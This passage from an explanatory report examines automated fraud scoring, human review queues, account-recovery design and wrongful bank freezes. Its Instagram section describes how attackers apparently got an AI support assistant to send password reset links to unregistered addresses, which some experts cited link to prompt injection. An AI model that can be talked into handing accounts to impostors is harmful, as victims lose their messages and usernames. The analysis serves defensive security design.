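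The 2023 experiment had 50 simulated analysts. Some relied heavily on the model's score, some looked at only a few details, and some were more likely to wrongly refuse older applicants. Alves and colleagues set the costs with a formula from Charles Elkan's earlier work. If t is the probability of fraud above which refusing is cheaper than accepting, a wrongful refusal costs t/(1 − t) times as much as a missed fraud. This reverses the example's calculation by working out the relative costs from the threshold. The example's threshold of 50/550 implies that a wrongful block costs a tenth as much as a missed fraud, while the experiment's threshold of 0.051 made a wrongful refusal cost about a nineteenth as much.

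In the simplest arrangement, the software refused the 5% of applications with the highest scores, assigned the next highest to analysts at random until the analysts had no capacity left, and accepted the rest. Two other versions predicted each analyst's errors and assigned cases accordingly. The researchers tried 300 scenarios with different workloads, absences and mixes of analysts. With the full mix of analysts, random assignment cut the combined cost of errors by 16% to 19% compared with the model alone, while the versions that predicted errors cut it by 14% to 17%. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few frauds to predict the analysts' mistakes well. One of the two versions beat random assignment when the whole team consisted of analysts with simpler habits, such as relying on the score.

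The second experiment, reported in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), used teams of nine simulated analysts. The researchers estimated how likely each analyst was to decide each case correctly. For each past case they used only one analyst's decision, which is what a real company's records would contain. An optimisation program then assigned a whole batch of cases at once, within each analyst's capacity, so that a skilled analyst's last free slot would not go to an easy case just before a hard one arrived.

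Across six scenarios, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one scenario with moderate costs, the errors from 100 alerts cost as much as 4.6 missed frauds when the model decided alone, 4.0 when cases went to the team at random, and 3.4 with the new method. In another scenario, where wrongful refusals cost the least and the software raised fewer alerts, the method did no better than random assignment.

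These results provide little evidence about how many cases need a person. The 2024 experiment gave each analyst and the model roughly a tenth of the alerts, so analysts always handled about nine-tenths of them. It tested who should receive each case, but a company considering automation first wants to know whether a person needs to review the case at all. The savings also depend on simulated analysts whose errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. The errors of a tired or new analyst may be less predictable.

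### Evidence from real reviewers

More recent research on learning to defer still mostly uses artificial experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), for example, built its experts from people's labels for small photographs of objects and then added errors. The closest test with working security analysts examined a simpler form of routing. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) evaluated an AI agent that sorts emails that employees report as possible phishing, which is an attempt to trick the recipient into revealing a password or opening something harmful. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

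The trial divided 167 professional analysts into three groups and asked each analyst to judge 25 emails. The control group received them in random order with no help. The second group received the emails that the agent had classified as malicious first, along with its verdicts and reasons. The third group got the same order but did not know that an agent had chosen it. The agent had made no mistakes on the original 93 emails, so Bono introduced some, which brought its accuracy closer to what Microsoft had measured elsewhere.

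In practice, the product closes emails it judges harmless and sends only the others to analysts. Bono estimated the effect of this routing by combining the analysts' answers on the suspicious emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest. With the original mix, in which about 12% of emails were malicious, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. With 20% malicious emails and a less accurate agent, the figure was 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from not having to read the emails the agent had closed.

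These gains depend on how many malicious emails the agent misses. If it recognises only 80% of them, it closes the other 20% without anyone reading them. The estimated share of malicious emails caught still did not differ significantly from the control group's, because unaided analysts also missed about a fifth. Showing analysts the closed emails as well might not have helped much, because those who saw the agent's verdict tended to agree with it.

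The control group's results give a measured error rate for professional reviewers, which the simulations lack. The reviewers missed 21% of malicious emails and wrongly flagged 35% of the emails that the agent had correctly judged harmless. With these rates in the formulas, the review band shrinks to between 0.055 and 0.20. In the table's example, only the 500 cases in the 10% group would go to a reviewer, taking 50 hours. The total cost would be $144,125, only about $7,000 less than with no reviewers. Fraud analysts with full customer records might do much better. The trial's participants also earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, which may have encouraged them to flag doubtful cases. Still, a company that hasn't measured its reviewers' error rate has no good reason to assume that it is only 10%.

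Routing can change how accurate reviewers are. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral methods tend to send people a disproportionate share of whichever category was rare in the training data. On a set of chest X-rays, three methods that deferred about 10% of all cases deferred between 38% and 48% of the cases with one rare condition.

They then asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. When the images were evenly mixed, participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly. When 90% of the images were smooth, the figure was only 62%. The same thing happened in reverse when most images were not smooth. After a long run of identical answers, participants who switched to the other answer were more likely to be wrong, perhaps because they had expected a more even mix.

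In a queue of fraud flags where 92% of cases are innocent, the same tendency would lead reviewers to block more innocent customers. Research on airport screening has found the opposite tendency, in which people miss rare dangerous items. Sorting galaxies is very different from judging fraud, so we can't tell from these studies which error would grow. A company therefore has reason to measure m and w on the queue its reviewers face, and to measure them again after moving the limits. Pesenti and colleagues also suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven.

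### Where the calculation fails

The limits make sense only if the model's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of cases scored 0.30 are fraudulent, and likewise for other scores. Many models put cases in roughly the right order without being calibrated. Because fraud is rare, for example, developers sometimes train a model on a sample that is half fraudulent. If they don't correct for this, a score of 0.5 can correspond to a true probability of one in a thousand when the model scores the example's million actions. Software that treated the score as a probability would then block a customer who was almost certainly innocent.

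Small errors in the estimated probabilities matter too, especially near the lower limit. An error of two percentage points hardly affects a case at 0.25, but at 0.03 it can determine whether anyone reviews the case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each category. A company can similarly start with the calculated limits and adjust each one after checking how cases near it turned out.

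Attackers can also learn where the limits are. In the table, fallible reviewers never see the 6,000 cases in the lowest group, because only 1.5% of them are fraudulent. A thief who learns what these cases look like, perhaps by testing small purchases, can imitate them. If thieves added 300 frauds to this group, its fraud rate would rise to about 6% and it would belong in the review band. But the scores would stay low until victims reported the fraud, and by then the company could have lost another $150,000. Keeping the limits secret makes them harder to find, and reviewing a few low-scoring cases at random gives the company a chance to notice the fraud sooner.

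The cost figures can leave out most of the harm. A company might estimate the cost of a wrongful block at $50, counting a support call and some lost business, but the customer may have missed a rent payment or lost access to her messages for a week. If the full harm is $500, the threshold for blocking rises from 0.09 to 0.50, and the band for the reviewer with 10% errors moves to between 0.11 and 0.89. Reviewers would then see the 650 cases in the 60% group instead of the 4,000 mostly innocent cases in the 10% group, which the software would allow. Choosing a cost figure therefore partly means deciding whose losses count, and an analyst shouldn't do that alone.

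The software should use the amount at stake in each case instead of a standard $500, because the amount changes the threshold for blocking. If a wrongful block costs $50, the threshold is about 0.71 for a $20 purchase and about 0.01 for a $5,000 transfer. A company also needs to count wrongful blocks separately for each group of customers, because a low total cost can hide a large difference between groups. In the 2023 Feedzai experiment, the model alone wrongly refused applicants in one age group about three times as often as those in the other, and models trained on these data tend to raise more false alarms about people aged 50 and over. Sending cases to the simulated analysts at random slightly widened the gap.

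The hardest problem to correct is that the company never learns whether many of its decisions were right. If the software blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether it was legitimate unless the customer complains. If the software allows it, a fraud may come to light only weeks later. Where a reviewer decided, the company has only her opinion, which may be wrong. In the example, the reviewer with a 10% error rate would block 171 of the 190 frauds among her 4,000 cases, and 381 legitimate actions. If the company recorded all 552 blocks as confirmed fraud, more than two-thirds of those labels would be wrong, and the next version of the model would be trained on them.

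More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. Deng proves that past outcomes and current scores can't establish how risky today's automated decisions are. Two companies could have identical records up to this morning, yet every case the software is now approving could be legitimate at one and fraudulent at the other. Nothing in the records distinguishes the two companies, so any guarantee has to rest on an assumption about how quickly fraud can change.

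To make that assumption useful, a company needs the true outcomes of a randomly chosen audit sample. Checking the sample takes reviewers' time, and the results become less useful as they age. Deng simulated this on a set of Bitcoin transactions, checking 20% of them at random. The evidence was strong enough to automate 75% of decisions when the true outcomes were available at once, but only 42% when they arrived seven time periods late.

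## Account recovery and password resets

A fraud score relies on signs that distinguish thieves from customers, such as an unfamiliar device or a forgotten password. In account recovery, both groups often show many of the same signs. A customer who has lost her phone may be writing from a borrowed laptop, without her password or a login code, and a thief who knows only her username can look the same. Recovery is especially difficult because the service has to identify someone who has lost the usual means of proving who she is.

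Personal questions are a less reliable way to verify an account's owner than they seem. The criminals who bribed Coinbase's support staff, for example, could have answered many questions about their victims from the stolen records. An honest owner may fail because she doesn't remember which street she lived on when she opened the account.

A good recovery process first checks whether the person requesting access controls something the owner registered before losing access, such as a mailbox, a printed code or a phone number, because a thief is less likely to control it. If the person controls none of these, the process becomes slower and more cautious. A service may offer recovery through a web form, an app, a telephone line and a chat, each with its own software, and all of them need to follow this process because thieves will use the weakest route.

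### The Instagram breach

Meta explained the cause of the 2026 Instagram breach in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska. People locked out of Instagram could ask an AI-assisted recovery tool, High Touch Support, to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected any address that didn't match the one on the account. Because of a bug in what Meta calls "a separate code path", it did not verify the match properly and sent links to addresses unconnected with the account. Whoever received a link could set a new password and, if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, log in.

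Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May. Its *Notice of security incident* (2026), addressed to users on 12 June, dates the exposure from 17 April, 44 days before the discovery. Some people may have known about the flaw earlier, since Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* cites a report that Telegram users had discussed it since March.

Meta's letter does not explain how the company found out about the breach. Instructions for the attack began to spread on Telegram the same day, 31 May, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The attackers' publicity may therefore have ended the breach. Auditing a sample of completed resets could have exposed it sooner.

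Meta stated in a Maine filing that 20,225 people were potentially affected, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). That averages about 460 accounts a day. The intruders could have read direct messages and seen the owners' contact details and dates of birth, but Meta said it did not know what information, if any, they had accessed.

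Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, cite internal Meta documents that give a larger total of about 34,000 accounts attacked, of which 20,000 were breached. The article doesn't explain why the other 14,000 weren't breached, but a second factor may have kept the attacker out after a reset. More than 3,500 accounts lost their usernames, and short usernames can be resold. Intruders also used some well-known accounts, including the Obama White House's, to publish political messages.

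### Repair and aftermath

Meta says that on the day it discovered the flaw, it disabled the tool and cancelled all outstanding reset links from the faulty path. It required anyone using a potentially affected account to authenticate first and told the owners to reset their passwords. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

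A week later, Meta told users that it had fixed the bug. This meets the condition for relaunching the disabled tool but doesn't show that Meta has done so. In September 2026, the Swedish outlet Dagens PS wrote in *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* that Meta would extend its recovery help to more countries. The article appears to rely on Meta's launch announcement from March, so it is weak evidence that the tool has returned.

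It is also unclear how much Meta switched off. Isaac and Tan saw internal documents recording a decision to leave all products on and pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords. That chat could be the same tool, under another name, that Meta told Nebraska it had disabled. If so, Meta removed one route to recovery and kept the rest open while it reviewed them.

Some users said that takeovers continued after Meta announced on 1 June that it had resolved the problem. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked as hackers claim Meta only removed* relays a claim from Telegram that Meta had hidden the tool without repairing the system behind it. Meta contradicted this in a letter a few days later, saying it had removed the faulty path from its live systems. No independent source has confirmed either version. Some owners may have learned only in June about thefts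 in May.

Meta reported the breach to several state attorneys general, but that doesn't mean any of them opened an inquiry. The lawsuits over hacked accounts that the press has reported concern Facebook. A *Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed some 19 months before the breach began, accuses Meta of failing to keep its promises to protect accounts from hackers. In June 2026, MLex's *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions on* (2026) described Meta's attempt to dismiss claims by Facebook users whom hackers had locked out. Meta argued that its terms of service did not contain the guarantee that the users' contract claim relied on. It could use the same defence against Instagram users who sue over the breach.

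### Disputed facts

Meta and the press describe the figure of 20,225 differently. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI*, from this week in security, reported that Meta had notified "at least" that many people. Meta describes its Nebraska figure of 37 users as an upper bound. It counted users without a second factor whose password someone had reset through the tool and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered, but some of them may have reset their own passwords. SecurityWeek applied the same reasoning to the national total, and The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* wrote "up to 20,225".

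Meta's reading is better supported because the company explained whom it counted. But the figure is an upper bound only if Meta's assumptions hold. It would leave out any victims whose accounts had a second factor or were entered before 17 April.

Sources disagree about whether a second factor protected accounts. Meta says that an attacker could log in only where the owner hadn't enabled one. The attackers said the same, according to Krebs on Security, which reports that their method had failed against every account with a second factor. They had little reason to understate what they could do. But Engadget cites security researchers who said that attackers took over protected accounts too. Android Authority reports that Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, lost a secondary account on which she had enabled a second factor. A thief could have taken that account in another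 way, so her report doesn't disprove Meta's explanation, but it does give Meta a reason to examine protected accounts as well.

The most important dispute for anyone designing a recovery process is whether attackers persuaded the AI or exploited a missing check. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, said AI support assistants, like human agents, are eager to help and can be tricked. In *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness*, a Reuters report republished by Inside Retail, experts linked the breach to prompt injection. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told reporters Isaac and Tan that some back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

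If Meta's letter is right, the attackers didn't need to make the assistant disobey its instructions. Its job was to send reset links, and attackers could have taken the same accounts through an ordinary web form connected to the same faulty path. But Meta has an interest in defending its AI, and no outsider has published an examination of the code. When Meta says the tool "functioned as intended", it also concedes that the design relied on another part of the system to catch a wrong address. One of the Reuters experts, Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift, similarly blamed missing access controls around the model. Under both explanations, the system must be changed to refuse the wrong address whatever request the assistant sends.

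Victims also had different experiences getting help. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram* reports that several said they had no way to take their problem to a person. Wong told Reuters that reinstating her account took about five to ten minutes. She is a well-known researcher who used to work at Meta, so she may have got help faster than most people would, and Reuters didn't report whether a person or software restored her account. Meta hasn't published how long the other owners waited.

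### Clorox and the human help desk

Human agents can omit the same kind of check. In July 2025, Clorox sued Cognizant, the IT services company to which it had outsourced its employee help desk, in a California state court and claimed about $380 million in damages.

According to Clorox's complaint, someone called the help desk several times on 11 August 2023, posing as an employee who couldn't log in. Agents allegedly gave the caller a new password and reset the employee's second factors without verifying who was calling. Clorox says the caller then obtained the credentials of a second employee, who worked in IT security, and used this access to attack the company's network. The attack disrupted production and deliveries. Clorox attributes about $49 million of its claim to repairing the damage and most of the rest to lost business.

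Clorox's complaint also says the agents should have directed callers to a self-service tool that verified their identity. If a caller couldn't use it, the agent was supposed to ask for the name of the employee's manager and a username, and an email would then tell the employee and the manager about the reset. Even if the agents had followed this procedure, a prepared caller might have passed, because a manager's name is often easy to find online. The email to the real employee might have been better protection, if it arrived before the caller had done much damage.

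Cognizant responded that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow range of help-desk services, that it had performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It blamed the losses on Clorox's defences. Both companies could be partly right. An agent may have handed over a password without a check, and Clorox's network may have let an attacker do far too much harm with it. The complaint quotes recorded calls, which are stronger evidence than an agent's memory, but Clorox chose the extracts. The $380 million is also Clorox's own estimate of its losses.

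### Would a human checkpoint have stopped the Instagram thefts?

A reviewer who could see the account's email address beside the one in the request would have noticed that they differed. But an honest owner who has lost access to her old mailbox also asks the service to use a new address, so the reviewer would have needed further evidence to distinguish her from an attacker. If the reviewer's screen relied on the same faulty check, it might have shown the new address as verified.

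A human reviewer would also have made mistakes. In Bono's trial with Microsoft's phishing agent, unaided security analysts missed 21% of malicious emails. If reviewers at Instagram had missed the same share of fraudulent requests, about 4,200 of the 20,225 accounts would still have gone to the wrong person. Judging a recovery request is a different task, so the real share could be much higher or lower.

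Human review might have helped most by slowing resets down. At six minutes a case, 460 fraudulent requests a day would take 46 hours of work, or about six full-time reviewers, and legitimate requests would add to the queue. A team of fixed size can approve only so many resets, which limits how fast thieves can steal accounts. A sudden backlog might also have prompted someone to ask why so many people were giving new addresses. A cap on resets to new addresses could have slowed the thefts and drawn attention to the surge without a reviewer.

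The two cases show that account recovery can fail in the same way whether or not a person handles it. In both, the service reportedly gave someone control of an account without confirming a link between that person and the owner. At Instagram, a correct comparison of two email addresses would have prevented the thefts that Meta describes, and software can make that comparison more cheaply and consistently than a person can. The cases don't show whether people or AI support assistants make more mistakes. Each became known because it went wrong, and neither Meta nor Clorox has said how many resets were handled correctly over the same period. One of the cases also rests on allegations that the other party disputes.

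The Instagram flaw exposed thousands of accounts because the software repeated the same mistake for anyone who found it. At Clorox, a few phone calls were allegedly enough to disrupt the whole company. A consumer service therefore needs to limit how many accounts one fault can expose, while an employer also needs to limit what someone can do with one recovered account.

### A check that nobody can skip

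A safer recovery process starts with the fixed rule described earlier, under which the mail system sends reset links only to the address on file. The mail system should look up that address itself, so that the rule also covers any chat or telephone line the company adds later.

Human agents, like automated systems, should be unable to send reset messages to an unregistered address. If agents can enter a different address, a persuasive caller will eventually get one of them to do it. Before each release, the company can test the rule by requesting a reset with an unregistered address through every recovery route. If any route sends a message to that address, the company should delay the release.

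NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* apply a similar principle. They recognise four methods of recovery:

- a saved code, which the owner printed or wrote down earlier
- an issued code, which the service sends to an address or phone number it has already validated
- a recovery contact, a trusted person whom the owner chose in advance and who receives a code on her behalf
- repeated identity proofing, in which the owner proves who she is again, for example with an official document

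Security questions are not an accepted method of account recovery. An issued recovery code must expire within 24 hours if the service sends it by email and within 10 minutes if it goes by text message.

To recover an account that requires two factors, the owner must enter two codes from different methods, enter one code and use a factor she still has, or go through identity proofing again. If one code were enough, a thief who broke into her mailbox could use recovery to get around the second factor. A shop or social network isn't bound by these rules and may choose looser ones. But if it lets a single email both reset a password and remove a second factor, the second factor adds little protection against someone who controls the mailbox.

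If the customer with the water-damaged phone can still open her email, a code sent there counts as one piece of evidence under NIST's rules, but she needs another. If she printed a recovery code when she opened the account, she can be back in within minutes. Otherwise, the check will delay or refuse her even though she is telling the truth.

This problem mainly affects people whose details are out of date, such as someone who registered with a work address and then changed jobs. A service can reduce it by occasionally asking logged-in users to confirm their contact details and save a recovery code. These reminders take a few seconds and annoy people who don't need them.

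### Notice to every existing contact

As soon as someone starts a recovery, the service should send a notice to every email address, phone number and signed-in device on the account, including any contact the request would replace. NIST requires notice after a recovery, but a warning beforehand gives the owner a chance to prevent a theft. The notice should state what someone has requested and when it will take effect, and let the owner cancel the request without logging in.

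Notifying an account's owner doesn't help much if the change takes effect immediately. According to Inside Retail, Wong wrote on X that someone had changed her password without her knowledge. She had also received several reset attempts. An owner who learns of an attack this way may be able to do little except start her own recovery.

When an account's contact details change, the service should keep the old ones for a time, perhaps 30 days, and let the owner use them to reverse the change. Otherwise, a thief who replaces the address on file will receive the notices meant for the owner, who would then have to prove her identity against details that the thief entered.

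A stranger who knows a username can repeatedly trigger warnings to the account's owner, and people who receive many false warnings may start to ignore them. Criminals also imitate these warnings to trick people into revealing their passwords. Limiting requests per account reduces the number of false warnings, but someone else's attempts may use up the owner's limit.

Notices can also endanger a user who shares a phone plan or mailbox with an abusive partner. The partner would learn that she is trying to regain her account and could cancel the request. A cancellation should therefore pause the recovery and send the dispute to a human reviewer, who can hear from both sides before deciding.

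### A delay before the change

If the evidence is weak, the service should wait before it grants access. Google's 48-hour wait, described earlier, gave an owner time to object. Apple's account recovery process, for people who can't reset their password in the usual way, can take several days or longer. Apple tells customers that contacting support will not shorten the wait, so a thief can't speed up the process by persuading an agent that the case is urgent. If someone uses a device already signed in to the account during the wait, Apple cancels the request, since this suggests that the owner still has access.

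The right length for a recovery delay depends on how quickly owners respond and how many requests come from thieves. Suppose a service delays 1,000 requests a month, 10 of them from thieves. Suppose also that half of the owners whose accounts are targeted object within one day, three-quarters within two days and nine-tenths within a week.

| Length of delay | Thefts stopped | Days waited by honest owners | Extra days waited for each extra theft stopped |
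|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 | 990 | 198 |
| 2 days | 7.5 | 1,980 | 396 |
| 7 days | 9 | 6,930 | 3,300 |

These figures are invented, but the pattern is probably common. Most owners who respond do so early, so each extra day of delay stops fewer thefts than the last but holds up honest users just as much. If 100 of the 1,000 requests came from thieves, the first day of delay would make honest users wait only 18 days in total for each theft stopped. A service should therefore save long delays for its riskiest requests.

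An average also hides large differences between people. Losing a photo-sharing account for two days may be only a nuisance, but someone locked out of their email for that long could miss a job offer or a flight. The service can help by telling customers exactly when the wait will end. It should not let them pay or plead for a shorter one, because thieves would do the same.

A long delay is often impractical for an employer, since an employee who can't log in may be unable to work. But an employer can check identity in ways a consumer service can't. The help desk can call the employee's manager on a number from the staff directory, or ask the employee to show her badge at an office. At Clorox, a call to the manager could have exposed the impostor before an agent changed anything. Reaching the manager may take half an hour if he is in a meeting, and an employee on a night shift may have to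 wait until morning. Employers can shorten these waits by authorizing a second person to confirm the employee's identity.

### Limited powers after recovery

An impostor may pass all of these steps, so a recovered account should start with limited permissions. For the first few days, the user could read new messages and post, but not remove the remaining contacts, change the username, download the account's history or send money. Full permissions would return after a fixed period without an objection, or as soon as the user provided stronger evidence.

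At Instagram, temporary restrictions on changing settings could have protected the owners of the 3,500 or more accounts that lost their usernames, about one in six of those breached. They would also have made the attack less profitable, because a thief can't sell a username he can't transfer. But these restrictions don't protect privacy. A thief who gets in for ten minutes can copy private messages, so the service might hide older messages until the restrictions end.

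The most important limit an employer can set is on what a recovered account can access. An employee who has just regained access may need her email and calendar immediately, but she can usually wait for administrator rights. If those rights require separate approval, an attacker who deceives the help desk once doesn't gain control of the network. The approver should contact the employee using the contact details on file instead of replying to whoever made the request.

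Temporary restrictions on a recovered account also limit what honest users can do. A shopkeeper who sells through her social media account may be unable to pay for an advertisement or withdraw her earnings for several days, and someone leaving an abusive partner may urgently need to remove the partner's phone number from her account. When the service restores access, it should list the restrictions and the date each one ends. A trained person should be able to lift a particular restriction after checking further evidence, but not all of them at once.

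### A trained person when no contact is left

Some owners will have no working contact, code or second factor. A fixed rule can only refuse them or let them in on weak evidence, so these cases should go to a person. The reviewer should look for evidence from before the dispute that links the claimant to the account. She might compare an official document with an identity the service verified at sign-up, or match a receipt to a payment the account made years ago. An AI support assistant can collect the documents and explain what is missing, but it should not tell the reviewer how convincing the claim is before she has formed her own view.

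The reviewer needs training in how impostors behave, and enough time to refuse a caller who is angry or in tears. Approval would only start the waiting period, and the notices and restrictions would still apply. A second reviewer should also have to approve the recovery of any account whose theft could cause unusual harm, such as one that belongs to a government or controls other people's money. A thief would then have to deceive or bribe two people without alerting the owner.

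The staffing cost may be manageable if the earlier steps work. Suppose a service receives 50,000 recovery requests a month and 2% of the claimants have no working contact method left. At 45 minutes each, those 1,000 cases take 750 hours, which requires five reviewers working 150 hours a month. If outdated contact details raised the share to 10%, the service would need 25 reviewers. Reminding customers to update their details therefore means fewer owners get locked out and fewer reviewers are needed.

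In October 2025, Google introduced recovery contacts, trusted people whom an account owner chooses in advance. If she can't log in, Google shows her a number, and the contact confirms the request by picking the same number on their own device. A friend who knows her voice may recognise an impostor more easily than a stranger at a support desk would. But friendships and marriages end, and a former partner who remains a recovery contact could help someone else get into the account. The service should notify the owner whenever anyone uses a contact, and remind her from time to time whom she has chosen.

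This last route is slow and intrusive for honest owners. They may have to send a passport to a company they don't trust, and people who lack official documents or have changed their names may struggle to pass. The company then has to protect the documents from thieves and bribed staff, which Coinbase failed to do. Claimants who are refused also need a way to appeal to a different reviewer.

Identity documents prove little if the service never knew who opened the account. Someone who runs a page under an invented name can show a genuine passport, but nothing connects it to the page. Unless the owner has other evidence of ownership, such as an old receipt, even a careful reviewer will have to refuse the request. The service should explain this when people sign up, while they can still save a recovery code or choose a recovery contact.

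## Freezing accounts and payments on suspicion of fraud

A bank that freezes an account usually knows who owns it, whereas a service that receives a recovery request may have no idea who is asking. The bank instead doubts a payment or something the customer has told it. If the doubt is unfounded, an honest customer loses access to her money, sometimes before anyone has told her about the freeze, and the harm is greatest if she has no savings elsewhere.

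### The case for freezing at once

Banks have a good reason to let software act before a person reviews the case. Suppose a thief gets into an account that holds $3,000 and sends himself $500 every ten minutes. Software that freezes the account just after the second transfer saves $2,000. An analyst who opens the case an hour after the first transfer finds the account empty. A freeze can't protect the money once it has passed through other accounts or been withdrawn as cash.

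Banks also receive false reports of theft. US law requires a bank to investigate when a customer reports a transaction as unauthorised, and the customer may be entitled to a refund. A dishonest customer can therefore withdraw $500, report the withdrawal as theft and try to collect the money twice.

The need for speed justifies an immediate stop, but not a long one, because the bank can investigate once the money can't move.

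### Bank of America's fraud filter

In 2020 Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 US states onto prepaid debit cards. Claims and fraud both soared when the pandemic arrived. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* describes identity thieves who preyed on people with legitimate cards, and criminals who had obtained benefits themselves and then filed false theft reports to get more. Those false reports could look the same on paper as reports from real victims.

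Until late September 2020, the bank could sometimes tell them apart by investigating. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), an investigation could include comparing where a withdrawal was made with the customer's home and habits, looking at cash machine footage, or contacting the customer. After a surge of theft reports that summer, the bank replaced these steps with a filter. From 28 September 2020 to 8 June 2021, if a report matched any one of three indicators, software concluded that no error had occurred and refused the claim. The order doesn't name the indicators, but the CFPB's announcement calls them "a simple set of flags".

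The bank also froze the account, so a customer who reported the theft of $300 could lose the refund and everything left on the card. The bank also rejected new benefit payments to frozen accounts. Customers went weeks or months without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction or car repossession.

The bank knew that the filter couldn't establish fraud. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that doing so would require a detailed review of each account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". The CFPB counted about 188,000 theft reports that the bank had wrongly rejected on the filter alone. The agency didn't publish the number of correct refusals, so nobody can work out from the order what share of the filter's flags were right.

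One episode weakens the argument from urgency. The bank had planned for the filter to freeze the accounts it flagged, but between 4 October and 2 December 2020 the filter only flagged them. After discovering this, the bank froze most of them on about 17 December, up to ten weeks after the flag. By then a thief would have had plenty of time to empty an account, and a customer still living on her benefits would have lost access to them just before Christmas.

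In late September or early October 2020, the bank also applied the filter to theft reports that Californians had filed since April and that it had already investigated and paid. It then took back the refunds on more than 11,000 of them. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only for customers who asked it to reconsider. The CFPB classed this practice as abusive because the customers had no way to protect themselves against it. The bank had told them the matter was closed, and they may have spent the money.

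### Barriers to unfreezing an account

In California, the letter refusing a claim didn't mention that the bank had also frozen the account. From December 2020, the bank sent a separate letter about the freeze several days after it took effect, but some customers never received one. Call centre agents wrongly told other customers that the state had ordered the freeze.

Customers could report a theft only by telephone, not online or at a branch. Between September and December 2020, they waited more than an hour on average to reach the team that took reports. Through September, that team had fewer than 300 agents for the whole country.

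Californians with frozen accounts generally had to prove their identity to the state's Employment Development Department, rather than to the bank, to regain access. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 per employee. In August it resolved 1% of calls. The bank was in constant contact with the department that summer but didn't warn it that the filter would send it more people.

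Until March 2021, the bank made exceptions only for customers whose hardship came to its executives' attention through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press. The bank could therefore restore access itself.

On 18 March 2021, the bank began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts. A block also stopped every transaction, but customers could lift it by verifying their identity. This let honest customers regain access to the rest of their money, although the filter was no better and the bank kept using it to refuse claims for almost three more months.

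### Penalties and the ban

The bank settled in July 2022 without admitting or denying the findings. It paid $100 million to the CFPB and $125 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It also had to repay wrongly refused claims and compensate customers for the time they went without access, at an estimated cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

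The order gives the bank's reasoning only through the September presentation, which relies on the volume of claims. That argument has some merit, since no bank can train thousands of investigators in a few weeks and the CFPB says the fraud was extensive. But the filter ran for more than eight months, which was long enough to hire staff or offer identity checks in branches. The volume of claims also doesn't explain why letters didn't mention the freeze.

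The CFPB's order, which applies only to unemployment benefit cards, forbids the bank to refuse a theft report or freeze an account solely because of an automated fraud filter. The bank must consider all relevant information and let Californians verify their identity with the bank itself, including in its branches. The ban uses the word "freeze", and the order separately describes how customers can unblock an account, so it seems to leave room for a brief automatic block that a customer can lift, though it doesn't explicitly permit one.

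Only part of the settlement is still in force. The OCC ended its order in June 2026, as regreport.info's *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (2026) reported. The agency ends an order when the bank has complied, when the remaining requirements no longer matter, or when the agency moves them to a new order (OCC, 2026), so the termination alone doesn't prove that the bank corrected every fault. The CFPB's order runs until at least July 2027 unless the bureau ends it early, which it doesn't appear to have done. The CFPB did end a different Bank of America order in June 2025, but that one concerned mortgage data.

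### U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank distributed unemployment benefits on prepaid cards in at least 19 states. According to the CFPB's *U.S. Bank National Association*, which summarises a December 2023 order, the bank widened its criteria for suspecting fraud in the summer of 2020 and then froze the accounts of tens of thousands of people who were entitled to their benefits.

Here the CFPB focused on how customers could get a freeze lifted. Nelson's *U.S. Bank to pay $36M for blocking access to unemployment benefits* quotes the agency's finding that the bank had not given them adequate ways to verify their identity from at least August 2020 to March 2021. In the bank's own data from December 2020, half of the identity submissions failed. Through January 2021, the bank also kept freezing the accounts of people who had already verified their identity.

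U.S. Bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. It told PYMNTS that its card programme had grown by nearly 4,000% and that it had helped the government deliver assistance. It paid $5.7 million to customers and a $15 million penalty to the CFPB, and the OCC fined it another $15 million.

The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) ended U.S. Bank's order that September, more than three years early if it had the same five-year term as Bank of America's. The bureau noted that U.S. Bank had paid the penalty and the compensation and taken steps to prevent future violations. It also waived any alleged failure to comply.

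### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into an accusation

A freeze at least implies that the bank hasn't reached a conclusion. But from October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's MiDAS, the benefit fraud system described earlier, accused people of fraud, fined them and collected the money.

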